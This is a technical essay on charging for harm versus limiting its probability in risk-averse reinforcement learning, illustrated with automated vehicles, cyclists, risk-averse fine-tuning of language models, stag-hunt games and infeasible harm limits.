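A fixed charge per injury lets the amount of harm vary, whereas a limit caps the harm and lets the implied charge vary. A vehicle that maximises expected return with a charge of 10,000 points per injury normally brakes in its lane, for a value of 91 − 5 = 86. If an urgent trip raises the return from moving into the cycle lane (B) to 300, the value of B becomes 300 − 200 = 100, so the vehicle chooses B and an injury becomes 40 times as likely. With a 0.1% limit on the probability of injury and no charge, the vehicle could use B in at most 2.6% of runs, and the implied charge would rise from zero to about 10,700 points per injury.

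Charging for harm and limiting its probability often select the same policy. The expected-return maximiser chooses C under any charge between 0 and 102,500, and also under any limit of 0.05% or more with the original returns. More generally, *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that in a convex problem the constrained solution also solves the penalised problem if the fixed penalty equals the Lagrange multiplier. The problem is convex for expected return and expected harm if the agent may randomise, because both are linear in the frequencies of its actions.

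When harm is priced into the return, the policy that was best under a limit may be only one of several solutions. Under a limit of 0.03%, the best policy was an equal split between C and D. A charge equal to the implied price of 102,500 makes C, D and every mixture of them equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the equal split.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a place between them. From each region it can stay or move to the middle, and from the middle it must go to one of the regions. Tossing a coin at every step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns this policy.

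Their remedy is to keep adjusting the prices after training and to let the agent's action depend on the current prices. If some policy meets every requirement with some margin, and the observed rewards are bounded and give unbiased estimates of the averages, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and the return is close to the best possible. The vehicle would alternate between braking and stopping as the price moved above and below 102,500. After a long period without injuries, however, the price would fall and the vehicle would take more risk with the next cyclist.

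Without convexity, there may be no penalty that gives the constrained solution, even as one of several tied minima. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin(x) equals the limit. If a penalty c × sin(x) replaces the limit, the minimum is at π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 when c is above 1, which is needlessly strict. The two endpoints tie when c equals 1, and no value of c gives the solution between them.

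The agent makes the same kind of jump when it maximises the CVaR of its own return. As the charge rises, it moves straight from B, which has a 2% chance of injury, to D, which has a 0.01% chance. No charge makes it prefer the mixture of B and C that was best under a 1.5% limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on practical grounds. Designers can't tell from a penalty coefficient how much harm will result, so they have to find the one that meets their target by trial and error. In one of the paper's examples, the goal was to set at least half of a neural network's parameters to zero. It took seven training runs to find a penalty that did this without zeroing far too many, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They argue that penalties also weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, while anyone can see that a limit has been raised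 from 0.1% to 0.2%.

They accept penalties for soft preferences, where no particular level is required. If society has settled on a value for a minor harm, such as a scratched fence, a charge applies that value consistently across situations, but a limit does not. The accountability argument is stronger for injuries, since few owners would openly state how large a bonus justifies a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist.

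### Language models trained on their worst answers

In some work on language models, harm makes up most of the return. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxic language. The return was a classifier's score for sentiment or lack of toxicity, minus a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. Toxic comments can hurt the people they are about, so in the toxicity tasks, unlike the film-review task, the agent's worst returns mostly come from its most harmful answers.

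The method applies standard CVaR training to RLHF, but it starts with every response in a batch, so that the model also learns from good ones, and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α. The table shows average scores for GPT-2, a small model, on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | After supervised training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
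| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw data) | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between the three training runs, which was below 0.08. For film reviews, the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51, so that gain is less certain. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a sample of ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 in the review task, a slight loss of fluency. These scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they can hide a few terrible answers.

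In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the tail of the answers themselves and trained a single model whose tail level a user can change without retraining. The CVaR results below are for a model with 70 million parameters on a task that scored answers for harmfulness, with higher values being safer.

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
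|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed α = 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Fixed α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers without making the broader average worse. The vehicle, by contrast, gives up a lot of average return to improve its tail. One likely reason is that the score doesn't reward helpfulness separately, so caution doesn't lower it much.

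A charge for harm can still fail under CVaR. The return includes the penalty for drifting from the original behaviour, so harmless answers with a large penalty can displace harmful ones from the tail of worst returns. In the toxicity task of Liu and colleagues, the score is minus the probability that a classifier assigns to "toxic", so it cannot fall below −1. An insult and an incitement to murder get the same score once the classifier gives both a probability of 1, just as an owner with capped liability pays the same for any injury above the cap.

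Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement and that there is no accepted way to choose α. An adjustable α also lets a user make the model less cautious, so they recommend restricting α to a tested range in fields such as medicine and law.

Other researchers keep harm as a separate cost and limit its tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) lists several such methods. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a model trained with a constraint that emphasised the costliest answers gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for a model trained with a limit on expected cost. But the first model had a higher average cost, and a reward model rated its answers less helpful.

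## How avoiding its own losses can lead an agent to put others at risk

When the vehicle beside the lorry maximised the CVaR of its own return, it moved into the cycle lane. This took it out of the way of the load the lorry was still shedding, but left the cyclist with less room. Charging the agent for injuries can prevent this, unless a liability cap or the agent's other losses weaken the effect of the charge.

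Besides swerving, an agent can shift danger to others by waiting or braking. A delivery robot that waits on a narrow pavement for a safe gap in the traffic protects itself, but pedestrians may have to step into the road to get round it. A vehicle that brakes hard to avoid hitting something ahead leaves the driver behind less room to stop. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021), an analysis of crash data, found that deceleration was associated with 49% higher odds of a rear-end crash when the vehicle was driving itself. Vehicles also brake more when traffic is already dangerous, so braking may not have caused the whole increase. In most rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles, another driver ran into the automated one, possibly because people cannot react in time when it brakes suddenly. The owner of the automated vehicle may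 lose little in such a crash because insurance settlements treat the driver behind as responsible, as Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Between a lorry and a small car

An agent can shift danger onto others without being selfish. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a patent for positioning an automated vehicle within its lane. When the vehicle is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right, it moves closer to the car to maximise net safety, presumably because a crash with the car would be less severe overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than lorry drivers. Goodall objects that this transfers risk from one party to another without anyone's consent.

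The physics of collisions explains the rule. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from how much a crash changes each party's speed. If A collides with B, the change for A is

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos θ),

where m stands for mass, v for speed and θ for the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the same for both parties, so their masses alone determine how they share the change. The table assumes that the automated vehicle weighs 1.5 tonnes, the lorry 20 tonnes, the small car 1 tonne, and a cyclist with a bicycle 90 kilograms.

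| The vehicle collides with | Vehicle's share of the change in speed | Other party's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 93% | 7% |
| Small car | 40% | 60% |
| Cyclist | 6% | 94% |

A planner that protected only the vehicle's own passengers would rather hit the small car than the lorry. A planner that minimised total harm would usually make the same choice. In the model of Geisslinger and colleagues, the chance of serious injury rises more than proportionally with the change in speed, at least until that chance passes 50%. Total harm is therefore greater when one person takes 93% of the change in speed than when two people take 40% and 60%. Only a planner that ignored the vehicle's own passengers would avoid the small car.

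Goodall gives two similar examples. A vehicle may keep extra distance behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. It would then crash disproportionately often with small, cheap cars, whose owners may have low incomes. And if a vehicle that tries to minimise harm has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet.

Human drivers make such choices about lane position and distance without much thought, and not always in the same way. Software makes them consistently, so a small imbalance in risk adds up to actual crashes. If moving a few centimetres sideways raises the chance of hitting a small car by one in ten million each time a vehicle passes one, a fleet that passes ten billion small cars a year will hit about 1,000 more of them.

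### When one crash hurts both sides

Suppose that a collision has probability p and would cause a loss of s to the agent and harm of h to another person. If two manoeuvres differ only in p, the safer one for the agent is also safer for the other person, whatever s and h are, because a lower p reduces both the agent's expected loss, p × s, and the other person's expected harm, p × h.

Tail aversion strengthens this protection. Suppose an agent faces a 0.1% chance of a collision that would reduce its return by 200 points. It would give up at most 0.2 points to avoid that risk if it maximises expected return, but up to 4 points if it maximises CVaR at the 5% level. The tail-averse agent will therefore accept a longer delay to avoid the collision, which also benefits the other driver.

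Unequal mass or protection weakens the effect. In a collision with a cyclist, the vehicle undergoes only 6% of the change in speed, and its bodywork protects the passengers. If the owner isn't liable for the injury, the agent's loss may be a scratched bumper, counted as 2 points. Avoiding the collision is worth at most 0.04 points to the same tail-averse agent, even though the cyclist may die. The agent and the cyclist still prefer the same manoeuvre, but the agent will do very little to make the collision less likely.

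The difference is small when most of the danger is to the vehicle itself. Goodall reproduces a calculation from a Google patent for a vehicle behind a lorry that could change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. Three ways of being hit by another vehicle add 5.5 points to the penalty for changing lanes. Hitting a pedestrian adds only 1 point, a penalty of 100,000 multiplied by a probability of 0.001%. Losing sensor information adds another 1.5 points. Leaving out the pedestrian would lower the total from 8 to 7, so it would change the decision only if the better view were worth between 7 and 8 points. These figures are illustrative, and a higher chance of hitting a pedestrian would make the omission more serious.

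Interests conflict directly when different manoeuvres lead to different collisions, as they did when the vehicle moved into the cycle lane. The same conflict arises in the lane-positioning case, with the driver of the small car in place of the cyclist.

### Selfish and ethical planners in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from several countries, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The "standard" planner ignored risk. The "selfish" planner minimised the automated vehicle's own risk. The "ethical" planner took everyone's risk into account and minimised a combination of the average risk, the differences in risk between road users, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

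For each possible collision, the ethical planner estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where Δv is the change in speed and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash reports, using the probability of a serious injury as the measure of harm. They fitted separate models for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Damage to property did not count, nor did anyone's age or sex. The risk to a person was the probability of a collision multiplied by H, taken at the most dangerous moment of the planned route.

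Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues examined the 100 highest for each group of road users. The selfish and ethical planners, which both take risk into account, lowered these risks for every group compared with the standard planner. One would expect even the selfish planner to protect others somewhat, since a crash hurts both sides. The ethical planner left the automated vehicle with a similar risk to the selfish planner, but the risks to others were much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Unprotected road users still faced the highest risks because they suffer more in any collision.

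In the simulated accidents over the 2,000 scenarios, however, the selfish and ethical planners caused similar total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the estimated risks partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. The study therefore shows that a selfish planner puts others at higher estimated risk, but not that it injures them more. The accidents are also a limited test of the harm model because the harm in each one is estimated.

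### Looking at risk from both sides

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the ethical planner for estimating risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective. Two parties to a possible collision can differ in how badly it would hurt them and in how well each can predict the other's movements. For example, a vehicle that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may measure exactly how much room it has, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues say the ethical planner accounts for neither difference, but its harm formula does account for unequal mass and protection, so the criticism applies mainly to perception.

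Tolksdorf and colleagues tested an egoistic planner, which counts only the vehicle's own risk, an altruistic planner, which counts only the risk to others, and a collective planner, which averages the two. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merging manoeuvres and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They ran the altruistic and collective planners three times in each scenario, with other road users' uncertainty about where the vehicle would go set to low, moderate and high.

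The collective planner put the vehicle at slightly more risk than the egoistic planner did, but its combined risk was no higher at any level of uncertainty. Some scenarios contained more than 20 other road users, so a small increase in one vehicle's risk could make many people safer.

The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk. It put the vehicle itself in much more danger, but other road users were not consistently much safer than under the collective planner.

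| Planner | Others' uncertainty about the vehicle | Distance travelled (m) | Distance to the nearest vehicle (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | Not considered | 92.6 | 9.3 |
| Collective | Low | 94.2 | 9.1 |
| Collective | High | 91.6 | 9.5 |
| Altruistic | Low | 99.7 | 7.8 |
| Altruistic | High | 91.0 | 9.6 |

When other drivers could predict the vehicle's movements well, the altruistic planner treated the space around them as safe and drove through it. Compared with the egoistic planner, it took the vehicle about 7 metres further and brought it 1.5 metres closer to the nearest other vehicle. The planner did not account for the vehicle's own uncertainty about where the others would go, although a wrong prediction by either side can cause a collision.

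The simulations probably understate the conflict of interests. Tolksdorf and colleagues simplified how they calculated severity for other road users, and they expect a better calculation to make the two sides' risks more unequal. A model that fully reflected the difference between a car and a bicycle might therefore show a larger benefit from the collective planner.

Neither study tests own-return CVaR, so it is unclear how the planners would behave if they gave extra weight to their worst outcomes. In both simulations, traffic also does not react to the vehicle. Real drivers would brake for a vehicle that turned in front of them, which would prevent some of the simulated collisions. But a selfish planner that expected them to brake could learn to turn in front of them more often.

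### Tail-averse agents in games

Games with two agents show how each responds to the other. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) describes two cars approaching each other, each behind a slow tractor. Each car can stay in its lane or overtake. The first number in each cell is the agent's return and the second is the other driver's.

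| | Other car stays | Other car overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| Agent overtakes | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

An agent that maximises expected return will overtake if the chance that the other car overtakes is below 23%, whereas one that maximises CVaR at the 5% level will overtake only if that chance is below about 1.2%. Staying in lane is also better for the other driver, whatever that driver does, so in this game an agent that avoids its own losses protects both drivers.

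Slumbers and colleagues tested a simulated version with agents that avoided variance in their own reward rather than a low CVaR. These agents waited until the oncoming lane was clear before overtaking. They crashed in an average of 5.5 out of 50 test runs, compared with 38.5 to 43 for agents trained with five other methods. Their average reward was also higher in this test.

The same agents also put their partners at risk in a stag hunt, a game in which two players can catch a stag only by hunting together. A player who hunts alone gets hurt, while gathering plants is safe. The agents that avoided variance gathered plants. When Slumbers and colleagues paired them with agents that had learned to hunt, the stag repeatedly caught the hunters while the cautious agents stayed safe. When both players were cautious, the stag caught them 5.7 times on average, within the range of 2.8 to 6.8 for the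 other methods, so caution did not clearly reduce injuries there either.

Another stag hunt, from *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026), shows how CVaR leads to this outcome. Each player gets 5 points for hunting together, 2 for gathering and −5 for hunting alone. Suppose the partner hunts 95% of the time. Hunting then earns the agent an average of 4.5 points, so an agent that maximises expected return hunts. But in the worst 5% of runs the partner doesn't hunt, so the CVaR of hunting at the 5% level is −5. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level gathers instead, for a certain 2 points. Gathering instead of hunting lowers the agent's average by 2.5 points and the partner's by 9.5, from 4.85 to −4.65. The agent would hunt only if the partner hunted at least 98.5% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent that maximises expected return.

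Ganguly and colleagues reach the same conclusion for entropic value-at-risk, a risk measure similar to CVaR but more pessimistic. Using a normal approximation, they show that applying it to the agent's return always raises the level of trust needed for cooperation. This matters most when both agents are still learning, because each tries out different actions, which makes it look unreliable to the other. They propose leaving the agent's objective unchanged and taking smaller learning steps towards or away from hunting when the partner is unpredictable.

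Risk aversion can also make an agent more helpful. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a job that only one of two agents needs to do. If either does it, both receive 1 point, but the one that does it loses 0.4. Suppose again that the partner cooperates 95% of the time. The agent receives 0.95 on average if it leaves the job to the partner and a certain 0.6 if it does the job itself, so an agent that maximises expected return leaves it. At the 5% level, the CVaR of leaving it is zero, because the partner does nothing in the worst 5% of runs. A tail-averse agent therefore does the job, and its partner can rely on it to do so.

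Qu and colleagues prove that free-riding decreases in two-player games of this kind as the agents become more averse to uncertainty about each other's behaviour. They use another risk measure related to CVaR, in which an imaginary adversary changes the partner's behaviour but is penalised for large changes. In a simulated kitchen, ordinary training always produced pairs in which one agent stood still while the other worked, whereas both agents worked after risk-averse training. In a game of tag, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse with their training partners but better with new ones.

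The method also helped pairs of small language models that discussed school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models answered correctly rose in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points. But all these agents share a reward, so the results concern partners with a common goal, not bystanders.

In the stag hunt, the agent's safe option of gathering plants leaves the partner alone with the stag, whereas in the shared job, the safe option of doing the job also protects the partner. Driving includes both kinds of situation. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) found that risk-averse agents kept a greater distance from risk-seeking ones and gave way to them more often at junctions and roundabouts and when merging. That gives the other driver more room, but a vehicle that moves towards a cyclist to avoid an aggressive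 driver puts the cyclist at risk.

Research on games in which agents use CVaR has mostly concerned topics other than the risk to others. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists CVaR as the second most common risk measure in the field, with applications such as energy sharing between households with solar panels. *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* (2024) analyses how agents that each minimise the CVaR of their own costs can learn to reach an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own action. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the stag hunt, two tail-averse agents are in equilibrium when both gather plants, although both would earn more by hunting together.

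### Experiments with CVaR in traffic

No published experiment appears to maximise the CVaR of a vehicle's or robot's own return and also measure the harm it does to others. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. Its simulated vehicle crosses or merges at junctions where parked cars or other obstacles hide some of the traffic, and it can choose its actions by the CVaR of its own return. The vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses points whenever a separate safety system intervenes. The safety system assumes, for example, that a vehicle is approaching at top speed just out of sight.

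The trained vehicle crossed 8 seconds faster on average than one trained with a standard method, and it needed 83% fewer interventions than a rule-based controller. No collisions occurred with any method, so the experiment cannot show whether tail aversion shifts collisions onto others. Some of the simulated drivers gave way, but the measures Kamran and colleagues used (crossing times, interventions and how smoothly the vehicle drove) do not show how much of the time saved came from making those drivers brake.

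Other experiments with own-return CVaR include no third parties that the agent could harm. The car that Mead and colleagues trained with Return Capping minimised only its own travel costs, and the guard in their maze was there as a danger to the agent. To detect a transfer of risk, an experiment would need at least one manoeuvre that is safe for the agent but dangerous for someone else, and would need to record the agent's losses and the other party's separately.

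Recent work on driving and crowds more often applies CVaR to a measure of safety. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) models a robot among pedestrians as a CMDP and uses CVaR to control the risk, based on predictions of where each person will walk. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a vehicle without CVaR, using a cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, and emphasizes rare, dangerous events. In tests based on real traffic data, this cost was lower than with the comparison methods.

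*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) limits the CVaR of a safety margin, such as the distance to a collision, so that the average of the smallest margins stays large enough. This protects the other party as well as the agent, because a collision involves both. But a margin measured only in metres does not distinguish between a lorry and a cyclist, even though the cyclist would suffer far more in a collision.

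## When no policy can meet the harm limit

A limit on harm only helps if the agent has some way of meeting it. Every set of available policies has a smallest attainable probability of harm,

δ_min = the minimum of P(H > h) over all available policies,

and a limit below δ_min makes the constrained problem infeasible. For the vehicle beside the lorry, stopping (D) is the least harmful manoeuvre, with a 0.01% chance of injuring the cyclist, so no manoeuvre meets a limit of 0.005%. Randomising doesn't help, because the risk of a mixture is an average of the risks of its parts.

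The outcome depends on the solution method. A linear programming solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no policy. A learner that adjusts a penalty on harm gives no such warning. Harm stays above the limit, so the penalty rises at every update without converging. Once the penalty passes 102,500 points per injury, an agent that maximises expected return stops every time. Its behaviour then looks settled, although it causes twice the permitted harm.

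An agent that maximises the CVaR of its own return can always choose a manoeuvre, because any finite list includes one with the highest CVaR. Here that is the cycle lane, which carries 400 times the permitted risk, and the designer gets no warning of this. Goodall sees an advantage in weighing risks because the method always produces a recommended action. A vehicle that follows fixed rules may stop completely when the rules conflict, which is often unsafe on a fast road.

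At the design stage, a report of infeasibility is more useful than a policy that exceeds the harm limit. The owner then knows that the job needs a better machine, another route or a higher limit, which somebody has to defend. Once the vehicle is moving, reporting infeasibility is not enough, because sending no new command is also a choice. A controller with a strict limit therefore needs a second rule for choosing what to do when no option meets the limit.

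### Trips, years and fleets

Feasibility also depends on the period over which the designer counts harm. If each manoeuvre independently causes harm with probability p, then n manoeuvres cause harm at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Encounters | Braking in lane (C) | Stopping (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 63% |

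If the total risk over 1,000 encounters is limited to 0.1%, each encounter can carry a risk of only about one in a million. Stopping carries a hundred times that risk, so no policy can meet the limit over 1,000 encounters, although the same limit is easy to meet for a single encounter.

Unless some option is completely harmless, any fixed limit on the total becomes infeasible as the fleet grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the same point about governments, since any large criminal justice system will almost inevitably imprison somebody innocent. Extra caution only delays the problem, as Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Suppose the limit on the total is 0.1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in a million, a thousandth of that limit. If every case only just met this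 standard, a million convictions would still have a 63% chance of including at least one innocent person.

Huemer also asks whose acts count towards the total. If everybody's acts count, each jury has to make up for the risks that earlier juries took, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty. If only a jury's own acts count, a jury that has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty where a new jury needs 95%. Similarly, a limit for a whole fleet of vehicles would make every car drive more cautiously as sales grew, while a lifetime limit for each car would make an old car drive more cautiously than a new one with the same software.

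A limit on the expected number of injuries avoids part of this, because expectations add across encounters. A limit of 0.0005 injuries per encounter is the same as 0.5 per 1,000 encounters, and the vehicle can meet both by braking every time. Probabilities don't scale this way because they can't exceed 100%.

### Dividing the limit between steps

A planner can check a long trip more easily if each step has its own limit. Boole's inequality provides one. If Aᵢ is the event that harm occurs at step i, then

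P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

The designer gives each step i a risk allowance δᵢ, and the allowances add up to δ. Any policy that stays within them keeps the total risk within δ, whether or not the steps are independent. When the risks are small and independent, their sum is only slightly more than the true total risk. For example, a thousand steps that each have a one-in-a-million risk add up to 0.1%, while the true total is 0.09995%.

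Boole's sum greatly overestimates the risk when the same trips are dangerous at several steps. Suppose a sensor is misaligned on 0.08% of trips, and on those trips the vehicle passes dangerously close to people at each of ten steps. The chance of at least one dangerous pass is 0.08%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. Boole's sum counts each bad trip ten times and gives 0.8%, which exceeds the limit. If every policy relies on that sensor, the step-by-step problem is infeasible although the original problem has a solution.

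An equal split can also exclude a trip with nine harmless steps and one junction with a 0.05% risk, because each step may use only 0.01%. The designer can fix this by giving the junction a larger allowance, but no division of the allowance stops the same bad trips from being counted more than once.

### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a related problem for moral theories that absolutely forbid an act when the probability that it is of a forbidden kind exceeds some threshold. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Under the theory, he must kill deliberate attackers but must not kill anyone who poses a threat innocently, and he doesn't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

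Suppose he may shoot if the chance of shooting an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier independently has a chance p = 9% of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own, but shooting both skiers is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2p − p², or about 17%.

The obvious answer, judging each shot separately, makes the verdict depend on the number of bullets, and it is hard to see why that number should matter. Jackson and Smith suppose that the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, which would be a single act with a 17% risk.

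Vehicle planners can have the same problem. Suppose passing a cyclist carries a 0.06% risk of harm, and the limit is 0.1% per plan. If each plan covers ten seconds and includes one cyclist, the vehicle can proceed. Extending the plan to twenty seconds on the same road brings in a second cyclist and raises the calculated risk to 0.12%, so the planner may find no permissible plan.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) applies the threshold to each person who would be entitled to object. Neither skier faces more than a 9% risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both. Huemer replies that two risks can fall on the same person, and that the rule favors spreading risk across more people. A threshold of 10% per person would forbid a soldier to end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant,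 but would let him end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it with its million inhabitants, since each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney applies the threshold to each choice separately. He counts the single bullet as two choices, because the marksman could have spared either skier. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a 17% risk and must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive but thinks the other ways of defending an absolute prohibition are worse.

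Huemer's solution is to give each harm a finite weight and multiply it by the harm's probability, as a penalty per injury does. This is consistent over any number of acts, but it removes the fixed limit. A designer who wants to keep a limit has to specify the period and the length of plan it covers, since a limit of 0.1% means little without them.

### Robots that freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how robots get stuck in crowds. The robot predicts where each person will walk, and the region where that person might be grows as it predicts further ahead. In a dense enough crowd, these regions cover every way forward. The planner then classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists.

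Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it predicts each person's path perfectly, for example when people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. The mistake is to predict their paths as if the robot were not there, although people in a crowd make room for one another. Trautman's planner instead predicts the movements of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that they all help to avoid collisions.

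Trautman compared robot planners over 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner.

The planner may therefore report that no policy meets the harm limit because its model overestimates the smallest attainable harm. Underestimating the harm is more dangerous. If the model predicts that everyone will step aside, but somebody hasn't noticed the robot, the real risk is higher than the calculated one.

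Stopping can also cause harm. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer distinguish "passive safety", which rules out collisions while the robot is moving, from "passive friendly safety", which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. A robot that halts just in front of a cyclist can meet the passive safety standard and still cause a crash.

Even slowing down can be risky. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an invented example in which a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1% because some pedestrians think it is giving way. If one did step out, the vehicle would still hit them at about 13 metres per second. The vehicle could avoid the collision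 by braking hard to a standstill, or by moving one metre out of the lane without slowing down.

### Plans that leave another plan

A vehicle often gets into an infeasible situation by following a plan that met the limit. Many planners look a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres away, can brake at 4.5 metres per second squared and plans one second ahead. A plan to keep the same speed for that second covers 15 metres without a collision, so it meets the limit. But the vehicle then needs 15²/(2 × 4.5) = 25 metres to stop and has only 15. If it can't steer round the obstacle either, it is in what Bekris and others call an inevitable collision state.

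A controller is *recursively feasible* if a permissible plan now always leaves a permissible plan at the next step. Designers usually ensure this with a terminal region, a set of states where the vehicle can stay within the limit indefinitely, such as standing in a lay-by. The argument runs as follows:

1. The vehicle has a plan of N steps that meets the limit throughout and ends in the terminal region.
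2. It carries out the first step.
3. The other N − 1 steps still meet the limit and still end in the region.
4. Adding one step of staying there gives a new permissible plan of N steps, and the argument starts again.

In the example, every plan would have to end at a standstill, so the planner would have to look further ahead and start braking before the gap fell below 25 metres.

Step 3 can fail when the limit concerns a probability. Let p be the present probability that the plan causes harm. The next observation may raise or lower this probability, but the average of its possible new values is p. If p already equals the limit, any informative observation has some chance of pushing the probability over the limit. For example, a pedestrian who turns towards the road may raise the risk of the current plan from 0.1% to 5%. Meeting the limit beforehand does not guarantee that the vehicle will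 then have a safer plan.

Planning for the worst case can restore the guarantee, but it makes the vehicle very cautious. In *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023) simulated a vehicle whose path another road user crosses. When predictions were highly uncertain, the worst-case planner kept 20.3 metres away at every risk tolerance and sometimes reversed. A planner that limited expected severity came as close as 3.4 to 10.5 metres, depending on the tolerance, and also avoided every collision. They expected existing proofs of recursive feasibility to carry over to the worst-case planner with few changes. They had no such proof for the other, more practical planner, so it could still run out of permissible plans.

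### What the fallbacks give up

The simplest fallback when the limit can't be met is to minimise the probability of harm and use return only to break ties. With a limit of 0.005%, the vehicle would stop. But this rule ignores how much return is lost for a small reduction in risk. Suppose the vehicle could also drive into a ditch, which would always lose 1,000 points and have a 0.0099% chance of injuring the cyclist. It would do so every time, preventing one injury per million encounters but giving up 1,050 points per encounter compared with stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of absolute priority "implausibly fanatical".

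Another option is to penalise only the excess over the limit, by maximising

E[G] − K × max(0, P(harm) − δ).

At a limit of 0.005%, the vehicle brakes in its lane if K is below 102,500 and stops if K is higher, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give harm. If the limit is feasible, a high enough K gives the constrained solution. At 0.03%, for example, any K above 102,500 leads to the even split between braking and stopping.

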